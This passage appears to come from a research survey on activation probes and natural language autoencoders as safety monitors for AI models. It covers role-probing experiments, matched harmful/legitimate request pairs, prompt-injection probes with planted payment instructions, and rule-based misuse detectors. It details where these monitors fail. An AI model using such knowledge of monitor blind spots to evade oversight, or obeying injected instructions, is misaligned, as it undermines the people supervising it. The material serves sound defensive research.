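| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the roles are easy to read from the full stream and almost as easy to read after removing the J-space component. That component contains so little information about roles that they can be read slightly better from 16 random directions.

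The comparison with random directions isn't perfectly even, because the random directions are the same for every sentence, whereas the lens selects 16 new ones for each activation, which may be harder for a linear probe to use. Dawlah and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes, which did no better on the J-space component than on the random subspace. But the accuracies they report, 0.522 for Qwen and 0.449 for Gemma-3-12B, look more like their results for unseen pairs, so they may not apply to this table. Still, an accuracy of 0.587 would be too low for a useful monitor.

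#### Steering the answer

A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the J-space when it assigns roles. To test this, Dawlah and colleagues changed the activations and asked the model "Who treated someone?" They measured the logarithm of the probability of "doctor" divided by that of "lawyer". In one example, the values before any change were:

| Sentence | Log-odds of "doctor" |
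|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The average is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient (the person acted on), a gap of 10.25. If an intervention adds 1 to all four values, the model becomes more likely to answer "doctor", but the gap stays the same, so the model distinguishes the roles as well as before. An intervention that changed which person the model treats as the agent should narrow the gap.

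The researchers fitted a role direction for each person and added it to the activation. In Gemma-3-12B, this moved the log-odds by 0.94 towards the agent or 0.99 towards the patient, depending on the sign, while a random direction had almost no effect. But adding the role direction didn't narrow the gap. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, adding it at the highest strength widened the gap by 0.18, and adding the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence widened it by 0.22. In Qwen, the role direction didn't even steer the answers consistently.

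Dawlah and colleagues conclude that these directions control a model's answers about roles but not how it assigns the roles. The evidence that they don't control assignment is weak. They fitted the direction to whatever made the model name a person in its answer, so it is unsurprising that the direction changed only the answer. A direction based on the difference between agents and patients would have been a better test, but that direction was too unstable to use at the end of the sentence.

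Dawlah and colleagues' check on the strength of their intervention also failed. They exchanged the lens directions for two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, which should have made the model name the other person. The probability of the other person rose by at most 0.0048 in any of the three models, below the 0.05 they required for a successful check. They accept that their steering may have been too weak to affect the roles. Gurnee and colleagues' exchanges might have succeeded because they covered all token positions, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited one token at one layer.

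#### Removing the lens directions

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions from the activation at the person's own token. They compared how much of its margin the model then lost on questions about roles and on a control question, which asked which of the two people matched a professional description. The "role-specific loss" below is the share of the margin lost on the role questions minus the share lost on the control question.

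| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Role-specific loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT needed something in the J-space to answer questions about roles. After the J-space content was removed, its accuracy on the control question was still 0.92. The result was similar with three versions of the lens. The same removal at the end of the sentence had no such effect in any model.

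The paper counts Gemma-3-12B as showing no role-specific damage, but "inconclusive" would be more accurate for this token. The loss was almost as large as in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but Dawlah and colleagues set it aside because the two tasks failed their test of equal difficulty, which makes the subtraction unreliable. Qwen's negative result is more convincing, because removing the lens directions disturbed the activation about five times as much as removing random ones and still caused no role-specific damage. Since Gemma-3-27B-IT is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and the only instruction-trained model, the experiment can't show which difference matters.

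Removing the J-space component damages the model's handling of roles, even though a probe can hardly read roles from it. The component may contain information that the model uses to work out roles. For example, "Passive" was among the strongest lens words in Gemma-3-27B-IT. To tell whether the doctor is the agent, one must know both whether the sentence is passive and whether the doctor comes first. A monitor that had only the first fact would have to guess, yet removing that fact from the model could cause mistakes. The experiments don't test this explanation.

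#### New pairs of people

A useful monitor has to work for people who weren't in its training data. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two of their pairs and tested them on the third. These are the results at the person's token:

| Model | Full residual stream | Stream without its J-space component | Random subspace of equal rank | J-space component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.594 | 0.626 | 0.713 | 0.524 |
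| Gemma-3-12B | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.613 | 0.514 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.510 |

The full-stream results are near chance. Tensor products predict this for unrelated pairs, because the probe also learns what distinguishes the particular people in its training data. Scores slightly above chance could mean that the pairs are slightly similar, or that part of the role code is the same for everyone. Separate, unrelated codes for each person and role would also predict poor transfer, so these scores don't show which kind of code the models use.

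They probably also understate what a linear probe could achieve. In Qwen, the probe on 16 random directions transferred better than the probe on the full stream. Those 16 directions are part of the full stream, so the full-stream probe could have matched that score by using only them. Presumably it learned features that worked better for the training pairs and worse for the new pair, though the random directions may also have been a lucky draw. Training on many more pairs might help.

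At the end of the sentence, transfer accuracy fell well below chance, to 0.283 for the full stream and 0.320 for the J-space component. The tensor prediction is chance accuracy, so it doesn't explain a reversal. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to their probing setup, because it affected every source, including the full stream. Whatever the cause, an operator who tested the full-stream probe only on familiar pairs, where it was right about 98% of the time, wouldn't discover that it was usually wrong on a new pair.

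All the sentences state plainly who did what, and none is about deception or an AI model. The results therefore show that a monitor based on the lens can miss a role even in easy cases, but not how well a full-stream probe would find the deceiver in a long transcript.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, so it could in principle state who does what to whom, as in "the model plans to deceive the user." Gurnee and colleagues mention such methods as a way to express relationships that their lens can't, but note that they require more resources and carry a greater risk of invented details.

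Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

|h − reconstructor(z)|²

The researchers first train both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation, then use a penalty to keep the descriptions close to ordinary English. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

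However, a verbaliser can reconstruct an activation well even if it gets the roles wrong. Suppose that the part of the activation that records who deceives whom makes up 2% of its variation, and that reversing the roles turns this part into a perpendicular vector of the same length. Describing the roles the wrong way round would then add an error of about 4% of the variation to a reconstruction that already misses 20% to 40%, so training would put only modest pressure on the verbaliser to get the roles right.

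Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were often right about the theme of a text but wrong about specifics. A description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. They therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated claims. This precaution is sensible but doesn't help much with roles, because "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" have the same theme.

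Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is true. They also question some of the experimental evidence about attitudes. In one experiment, researchers edited a description to say that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, converted the edit into a steering vector, and used it to change the model's choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the result as evidence about what the model believed would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since steering would have the same effect in each case. Even a description that had every role right would therefore not meet Chalmers's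 demand for attitudes as well as propositions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures how well one released autoencoder distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. The test uses the autoencoder's reconstructor to convert each candidate description back into an activation, then checks which result is closest to the real activation. A description of the right activation beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the original won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

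The test favors the method in one way, because it uses the real activation, which a human reader of the descriptions never sees. It may be too harsh in another, because Denamganaï assumes the original description is true, and autoencoders often invent details. If the original claim was also false, there was no reason for it to beat the false alternative.

The changed claims concerned the content of the conversation and didn't isolate roles. Denamganaï attributes the poor result to the fact that two descriptions with almost the same wording produce almost the same reconstruction. This would suggest that role errors are at least as hard to detect, since exchanging "model" and "user" keeps every word. But the reconstructor is built from a language model, and the full residual streams of such models record roles, so it might respond more strongly to an exchange of roles than to a change from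 "trademark" to "copyright".

Better training may reduce invented details in general. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported claims. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations compatible with it, instead of a single reconstruction. Two descriptions can then earn different rewards even if their average activations match. Across three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

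Whether descriptions preserve roles is still an open question. Dawlah and colleagues propose comparing a natural language autoencoder with the lens on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Their sentences would suit this comparison well because each has a counterpart with the roles reversed. Researchers could also swap the two people in a description, convert both versions back into activations, and steer the model with the difference. If the model then named the other person as the agent, and the gap between the two kinds of sentence narrowed, the description would contain role information that the model uses.

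## Tests of monitors on harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic

Dawlah and colleagues tested for roles by pairing each sentence with one that reversed the roles. Matched pairs of requests can test for harm in the same way. Both requests in a pair cover the same topic in similar words, but one asks for help causing harm and the other for help with legitimate work, as with the two requests about a malicious program. A monitor that responds only to the topic will give both requests about the same score. To score the harmful one higher, it has to respond to the requested action or its context.

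Ordinary test sets can't show whether a monitor detects harmful intent or only the topic, because their harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic too. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) varies the intent behind a task, but it tests how models answer, not what probes can detect.

Schwarz used 450 matched pairs in four sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm. Requests to translate, classify or defensively analyse dangerous material counted as legitimate.

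Authorisation affected the label only if the request mentioned it, since no probe could detect it otherwise. The same goes for intent, because identical wording can't reveal a difference in what two users want, as *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out.

Schwarz trained a probe for each of five models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 everyday instructions from another collection, Alpaca. The broad test used 320 other AdvBench requests and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, which contains questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to the matched pairs. These are the results for the main set of 70 pairs:

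| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

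The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. With the same thresholds, they blocked at most 3 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. An operator who tested the probes only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

### Why one threshold fails

The probes put the harmful request above its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so they do respond to something besides the topic. Three pairs with invented scores show why that isn't enough:

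| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Fraud | 6 | 5 |
| Lock-picking | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one in every pair, but the AUROC is only 0.67. Changing the topic shifts the score by 3 or 6 points, while harmfulness raises it by only 1, so the legitimate malware request scores higher than the harmful fraud request. A threshold of 2.5 catches all three harmful requests but blocks two legitimate ones. A threshold of 5.5 misses one harmful request and blocks one legitimate one, and a threshold of 8.5 blocks no legitimate requests but misses two harmful ones. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate is one third at all three thresholds, compared with one half for guessing.

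A monitor scores one request at a time, so it can't compare a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. It needs a threshold that works across topics.

Schwarz checked whether a better threshold would solve the problem by choosing one on some of the matched pairs and testing it on the others. The average of the two error rates was still between 0.229 and 0.329. The original thresholds were therefore badly placed for these requests, but the scores for harmful and legitimate requests also overlapped too much.

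The training data probably explain much of this. AdvBench requests differ from everyday instructions in both topic and requested action, so the difference between the averages reflects both. In all five models, the middle 80% of scores for legitimate matched requests lay entirely above the middle 80% for harmless XSTest requests, as we would expect if the topic raised the score. Length might also contribute. The probe takes the highest value of each activation component across the tokens, which cannot fall as a request gets longer, and requests in the main set are 20 to 38 words long. Taking the highest values can also lose information about how properties at different tokens are paired.

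### What the activations contain

Schwarz also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network on the same broad data, and these probes made different mistakes. They blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests in the main set, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The logistic probes ranked requests better than the original probes did, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893, but still missed at least a third of the harmful requests at their thresholds.

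Probes trained on matched pairs did much better. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, probes trained on some of the 70 pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest, and the average of their two error rates fell to between 0.036 and 0.114. These probes had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. So the activations contained enough information to separate the requests, but the original probes had relied on something else.

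That information may largely be wording. A classifier that only weighted words and two-word phrases had an AUROC of 0.955 on the main set after training on matched pairs, and adding predictions from activations to a text-only classifier didn't measurably improve its performance. The matching was also imperfect, since a language model that reviewed the pairs judged the two requests to have the same form in only 72% of its assessments. Legitimate requests may share phrases about training or prevention that distinguish them from harmful ones, so success after matched training doesn't show that the network represents harmful intent in context.

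Text-only classifiers also help to locate the cause of the original failure. When Schwarz trained them on the broad data, their AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test to between 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, so the broad data would mislead even a monitor that used only the text. The activation probes all fell less and kept more of the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests.

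Better broad data may improve readouts considerably. Schwarz fitted two more kinds of readout to 3,008 requests covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none of them from the matched pairs. These readouts give less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot across all requests. Their AUROCs on the main set were 0.943 to 0.974. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, they caught 61 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and blocked 9 to 18 of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, they blocked 5% to 14% of the legitimate requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. Schwarz also changed the prompt format and the pooling for these readouts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

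Another method, a simple co-occurrence detector, fired when the first eight tokens of a request resembled both a known form of request and a known kind of harmful content. Its AUROC was about 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Eight tokens may be too few to include the harmful part, but even with more tokens, co-occurrence would separate few matched pairs.

Schwarz also asked Qwen 2.5 32B directly which request in a pair would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly in 144 of 151 pairs, whichever request came first, while the probe on the same model ranked 132 correctly. The model had the advantage of seeing both requests together, but it could evidently make a distinction that the probe sometimes missed.

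Schwarz named this pattern an "entanglement wall" and set criteria for it in advance. A probe had to do very well on the broad test but score more than 0.10 lower in AUROC on the matched pairs. It also had to rank pairs better than chance, still average more than 20% errors with a new threshold, and have a confirmed problem at some threshold in use. The confidence intervals had to clear these limits. The probes for Llama and both Mistral models met every criterion. The results for the two Qwen models were mixed, mainly because their error rates with a new threshold might have been below 20%. The pairs are synthetic, so the false-block rates don't estimate rates in real traffic.

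### Phrasing and rules

Some probes depend on phrasing as well as topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training collections. A language model then replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. When the requests were rewritten again with a different structure but the same harmless meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

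These probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with at most 1.2% for Schwarz's original probes. The two studies' probes read different layers, combined tokens differently and used different thresholds, so a low false-alarm rate for one probe doesn't mean another will have a low rate, even on the same test.

Similar failures occur when the context is a written rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that correctly flagged a company for keeping personal data for 400 days when the rule allowed 90. The monitor still flagged the company after the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. Removing or changing the rule did not affect the accuracy of any activation probe or specialised guard model in the study. This was inevitable for the guards that never receive the rule, but the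 probes used activations computed from text that included it. The researchers also built a test that crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. A matched pair for a rule would need this property, because otherwise a monitor could pass by recognising suspicious scenarios.

### Prompt-injection probes

An indirect prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where an AI agent will read it, such as in an email or web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. This is also a compound state, because "Send the money to this account" is an injection if it conflicts with the user's request but ordinary information if the user asked the agent to pay a bill.

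*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) tested a probe on a model that reads website screenshots. The probe distinguished screenshots with a malicious banner from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then changed the banner's content while keeping its position, size and colours, and compared the probe's scores for the malicious banner with those for each replacement.

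| Replacement | AUROC, malicious banner against replacement |
|---|---|
| Meaningless characters | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.990 |

The probe easily distinguished a malicious banner from an empty box but not from gibberish, so its near-perfect score came largely from detecting a banner with text. However, the test used only 20 sequences, and the 95% interval for the gibberish comparison runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so meaning could still have a moderate effect. The malicious banner also scored higher than the harmless command in 18 of the 20 sequences. As with Schwarz's pairs, the probe ranked the two items within a pair correctly much more often than the AUROC would suggest.

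For injections hidden in a page's text, a classifier that used four numbers about length and position reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score was guaranteed because one of the numbers was the page's increase in length over its clean version, which an operator would not have. Still, the result shows that a classifier can score well on a test built this way without any information about what the page says.

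In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath extended this work in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* to six open models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. The usual test compares the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Seven numbers describing text length and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

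The researchers therefore compared each attack with other versions of the same scenario. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The file with the bill also contains a formatted message, apparently signed by the user, that asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. The "clean twin" is the same bill without the message. A "look-alike" keeps the message's formatting but only announces that a meeting has moved. Another version replaces the message with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The last version contains the attacker's request as plain text, and the probe should still flag it.

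Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data. The table gives the median share of cases that the probes flagged at their default threshold:

| Case | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar applications: matched training | New applications: standard probe | New applications: matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
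| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The probes with matched training also used a different classifier, but when trained on the standard data, that classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications, so most of the improvement came from the new examples. The choice of harmless examples also mattered. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding an equal number of clean moments from other points in the conversations cut them only to 45%.

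In new applications, the probes with matched training had lower false-alarm rates partly because they gave lower scores overall, which also made them miss many plain-text attacks. A text-only classifier also benefited from the same training data. In familiar applications, it flagged only 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes. But when Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on the training applications and tested on new ones, the classifier caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 82% for the probe.

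None of these cases changes the user's request while keeping the planted instruction the same. A probe could therefore pass them all by recognising instructions that look like an attacker's, without comparing them with the user's request. It might also recognise particular attackers in familiar applications, because the simulation reuses the same account details.

### High-stakes conversations

Probes can detect some broad compound concepts well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, including requests for medical or investment advice. "High-stakes" is a compound concept because it depends on what the person wants, the setting and what might go wrong.

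The researchers trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o. Their first examples relied on obvious words, so they varied the situations, tone and language, and removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". They then tested probes for Llama-3.3-70B on six varied datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and transcripts of AI models using tools. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors, and the probes used roughly a millionth of the compute.

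This task was easier than Schwarz's for several reasons. A question about a fatal dose is high-stakes whether a nurse or a poisoner asks it, so the topic is often a useful cue. The test collections did not consist of matched pairs, and the researchers removed conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated as intermediate or uncertain. However, the high-stakes and low-stakes examples came from the same collections, so a monitor could not have told them apart just by recognising a medical record, for instance.

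The monitors also performed worse at strict thresholds than the score suggests. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Hand-written examples revealed some of the probe's shortcuts. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering". Asking for a Barcelona itinerary before asking how to harass people in the street lowered the probe's score for the prompt, so a monitor can miss a harmful request when most of the text is innocent.

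Training the probe on just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would be used improved its results. This agrees with the findings on matched pairs that examples from the intended use can help a lot when the activations already contain the relevant information.

### The cost of false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, a monitor can catch nearly all of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of the 10,000 requests an operator receives are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 70% of harmless ones would catch 95 harmful requests and block 6,930 harmless ones. Only about 1.4% of its 7,025 alarms would be correct.

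The table below repeats the calculation for two other monitors. The second row uses rounded figures for one of Schwarz's better readouts on the main set. The third uses rounded figures for McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, treating "high-stakes" as if it meant "harmful".

| Detection rate | False-block rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
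| 95% | 70% | 95 | 6,930 | 1.4% |
| 94% | 13% | 94 | 1,287 | 6.8% |
| 43% | 1% | 43 | 99 | 30% |

The first two rows are calculated as if all harmless requests resembled the legitimate half of a matched pair. Most real requests have nothing to do with malware or fraud, so the share of alarms that are correct could be much higher. If only 5% of harmless requests were about such topics, and the first monitor blocked 70% of those and 1% of the rest, it would raise about 440 false alarms, and 18% of its alarms would be correct. But nearly 80% of the false alarms would fall on people doing legitimate work on dangerous topics, such as the security analyst.

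How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged requests. A monitor that refuses them outright would be of little use to the analyst, but one that sends them for a slower second check mainly adds time and expense. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much extra checking agents would need, assuming that 1% of the tool outputs agents read contain an attack. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send a median of 315,000 of every million outputs for a second check, and the probe with matched training would send 74,000. At one second per check, these would take about 88 and 21 hours, respectively.

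A stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, reduced both figures to about 20,000. At this threshold, the standard probe caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe with matched training caught 95%. Most of that gain came from changing the classifier, because the new classifier caught 91% when trained on the standard data alone. However, adding the matched examples cut the new classifier's false alarms on look-alikes from 44% to 2%.

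## Tests of monitors built to combine several signals

Schwarz's original probes reduced each request to one vector and one linear score. A monitor can instead combine several readings. It might join separate detectors with a logical rule, multiply readings together, select which tokens to use, or ask the model about the compound and read the activations that follow. These designs differ in which grade of compound they can detect and in how much work each new compound takes.

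### Logical rules over separate detectors

Security teams have long shared written rules for spotting attacks on computer networks. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, applied the idea to activations. They trained detectors for 23 "cognitive elements" and joined them with AND, OR and NOT. Some elements are topics, such as taxation or payment tools. Others are things the model does, such as making a threat, building trust or telling the user to click a link. The rule for a scam in which the model impersonates a tax authority is

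threaten AND taxation

and the rule for a romance scam is

engage emotionally AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) AND (payment tools OR any of seven instructions to the user)

The detectors learn each element in isolation. For "threaten", the researchers collected 300 short threatening texts, asked the model to revise each one while thinking about making threats, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They trained a small recurrent network on such recordings to recognise all 23 elements. The network estimates the probability of each element as a conversation proceeds. An element counts as present if its probability passes a threshold anywhere in a chosen window of text, and a rule fires when the elements present satisfy it.

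Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse in Mistral-7B. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations, 50 of which they set aside for choosing thresholds, and 500 benign conversations on related subjects. They also trained a classifier on activations from whole misuse conversations, about 1,000 per category. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign conversations that the monitor leaves alone:

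| Misuse | Rules over elements | Classifier trained on whole categories |
|---|---|---|
| Election propaganda | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Phishing | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Attacks on databases (SQL injection) | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Tax authority scam | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Average of all nine | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The average AUROC was 0.99 for the rules and 0.97 for the classifier. The rules flagged almost none of the related benign conversations, whereas the classifier flagged 35% of those related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections.

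However, the classifier was trained only on misuse conversations, so it had no examples of harmless talk about emails to contrast with phishing. Kale and Vishwanath cut false alarms sharply by adding such examples, and the same might work here. The comparison therefore shows only that rules beat a weak baseline, a classifier trained on misuse alone.

The ranking reversed on everyday conversations. The rules flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a general collection, and the classifier flagged 3%. This may be partly because many rules ran at once. If each of nine rules wrongly fired on 1% of conversations, independently of the others, at least one would fire on 8.6%. The low rates on related conversations depend on the set-up. In a separate comparison of activation sources, the chosen design flagged 14% of the benign conversations related to e-commerce scams and 9% of those related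 to racism.

#### What a rule checks

In these experiments the window usually spans the whole conversation, so a rule tests only whether concepts appear in the same conversation. In a hypothetical conversation, a user asks when a tax return is due, and the assistant explains the deadlines. Twenty messages later, the user asks for a villain's line in a school play, and the assistant writes, "Pay me by midnight or you will regret it." If both detectors work as intended, one detects taxation, the other detects a threat, and the tax-scam rule fires.

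A shorter window would avoid this false alarm but miss scams that develop over many messages. Requiring all the elements at the same token would come closer to detecting a conjunction, but it would miss at least 46% of the misuse conversations that GAVEL detected, because only 54% of them had any token with more than one active element.

Some elements have a role built in. "Threaten" means that the model makes the threat, and the instructions are those the model gives the user. These elements are like the role-labelled features that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, and they have the same limit. A rule can detect that the model threatened someone and that the conversation concerned tax, but not whom the model threatened or what the threat was about.

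A rule can also be too broad even when its parts belong together. The rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which a neutral article about an election also satisfies. GPT-4 flagged none of the benign conversations for this category when it judged them without the rules, but flagged 30% when given the definitions behind the rules. GAVEL flagged only about 1%, so its "create content" detector presumably responds to something narrower than the name suggests. An operator who writes a new rule based on the elements' names could therefore misjudge what it will catch.

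If a compound's elements already have detectors, the operator only has to write a rule to add it. Each missing element takes about 300 more short texts and another round of training. Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that generates elements, rules and training texts from a written description. On four sets of examples from existing collections, its rules detected 76% to 98% of the misuse, but these rates don't account for false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Running the detectors adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to generate each token.

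### Probes with product terms

A probe that multiplies readings can compute an AND of graded strengths or an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) added terms for products of two to five activation components to a linear probe.

In Gemma-3-27B, each activation has 5,376 numbers, so a separate weight for every ordered pair would require about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead use 64 squared readings:

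λ₁(u₁·z)² + λ₂(u₂·z)² + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)²

Here z is the activation averaged over all tokens of the request, each u is a learned direction and each λ a learned weight. This needs about 344,000 parameters. Squares are enough to produce products because

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

so two of the 64 readings could give the product of "harmful" and "real". The higher terms use cubes, fourth powers and fifth powers in the same way.

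The researchers trained the probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests with 86,800 training examples, many of them adversarial. They measured performance by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Across four language models, the full probe scored 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100 higher than a linear probe on the test data. Both kinds of probe scored 9.5 to 12.7 points lower on the test data than on the validation data, so the change of data affected the scores far more than the products did.

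Some gains were larger. Accuracy on requests involving private information or social stereotypes rose by almost 10 percentage points in Gemma. On ToxicChat, a dataset the probes were not trained on, false alarms fell from 12.5% to 8.0% while the detection rate rose from 79% to 82%. An ordinary small neural network of similar size achieved part of this improvement, so some of it may come from having a flexible boundary of any kind.

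#### Multiplying after averaging

The order of operations limits which compounds these probes can read. Suppose a request has two tokens and each property has strength 0 or 1:

| Case | First token | Second token | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties together | Harmful and real | Neither | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Properties apart | Harmful | Real | 0.25 | 0 |

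Oldfield and colleagues average over tokens before multiplying, which gives 0.25 in both cases. The probe therefore detects co-occurrence, unless the model has already combined the two properties into a separate direction at some token. Multiplying at each token before averaging would distinguish the cases. This would take more computation but wouldn't require a different kind of probe.

The products also don't show which concepts the probe has combined. For a request about building a nuclear bomb, the probe with products of two gave a score of 18.11, but the most influential pairs of neurons contributed about 0.005 each. An operator could calculate each pair's exact contribution and still learn little about why the probe flagged the request.

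Each new compound concept needs its own labelled examples and its own probe. Oldfield and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of requests and did not test small datasets, where they expect a greater risk of overfitting. They add each term to a simpler probe whose weights stay fixed, so an operator can keep an existing linear probe and compute the products only for requests where the linear probe's output is uncertain.

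### Choosing which tokens to rely on

Averaging has another drawback in long texts, where a short harmful request makes up a tiny part of the average. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

Most of their probes first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, so they can compute an AND or an exclusive-or at a single token before combining tokens. They differ in the next step. An attention probe has several "heads", each of which takes a weighted average of token scores, with learned weights that depend on the activations. For each token j, a head computes a relevance score sⱼ and gives the token the weight

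exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If one token has a relevance score of 10 and all the others have 0, that token gets 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of a million.

MultiMax avoids this dilution by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each head and adding up the results. But a longer text is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. If one harmless token in a million exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of a million tokens would have a 63% chance of raising an alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise that takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

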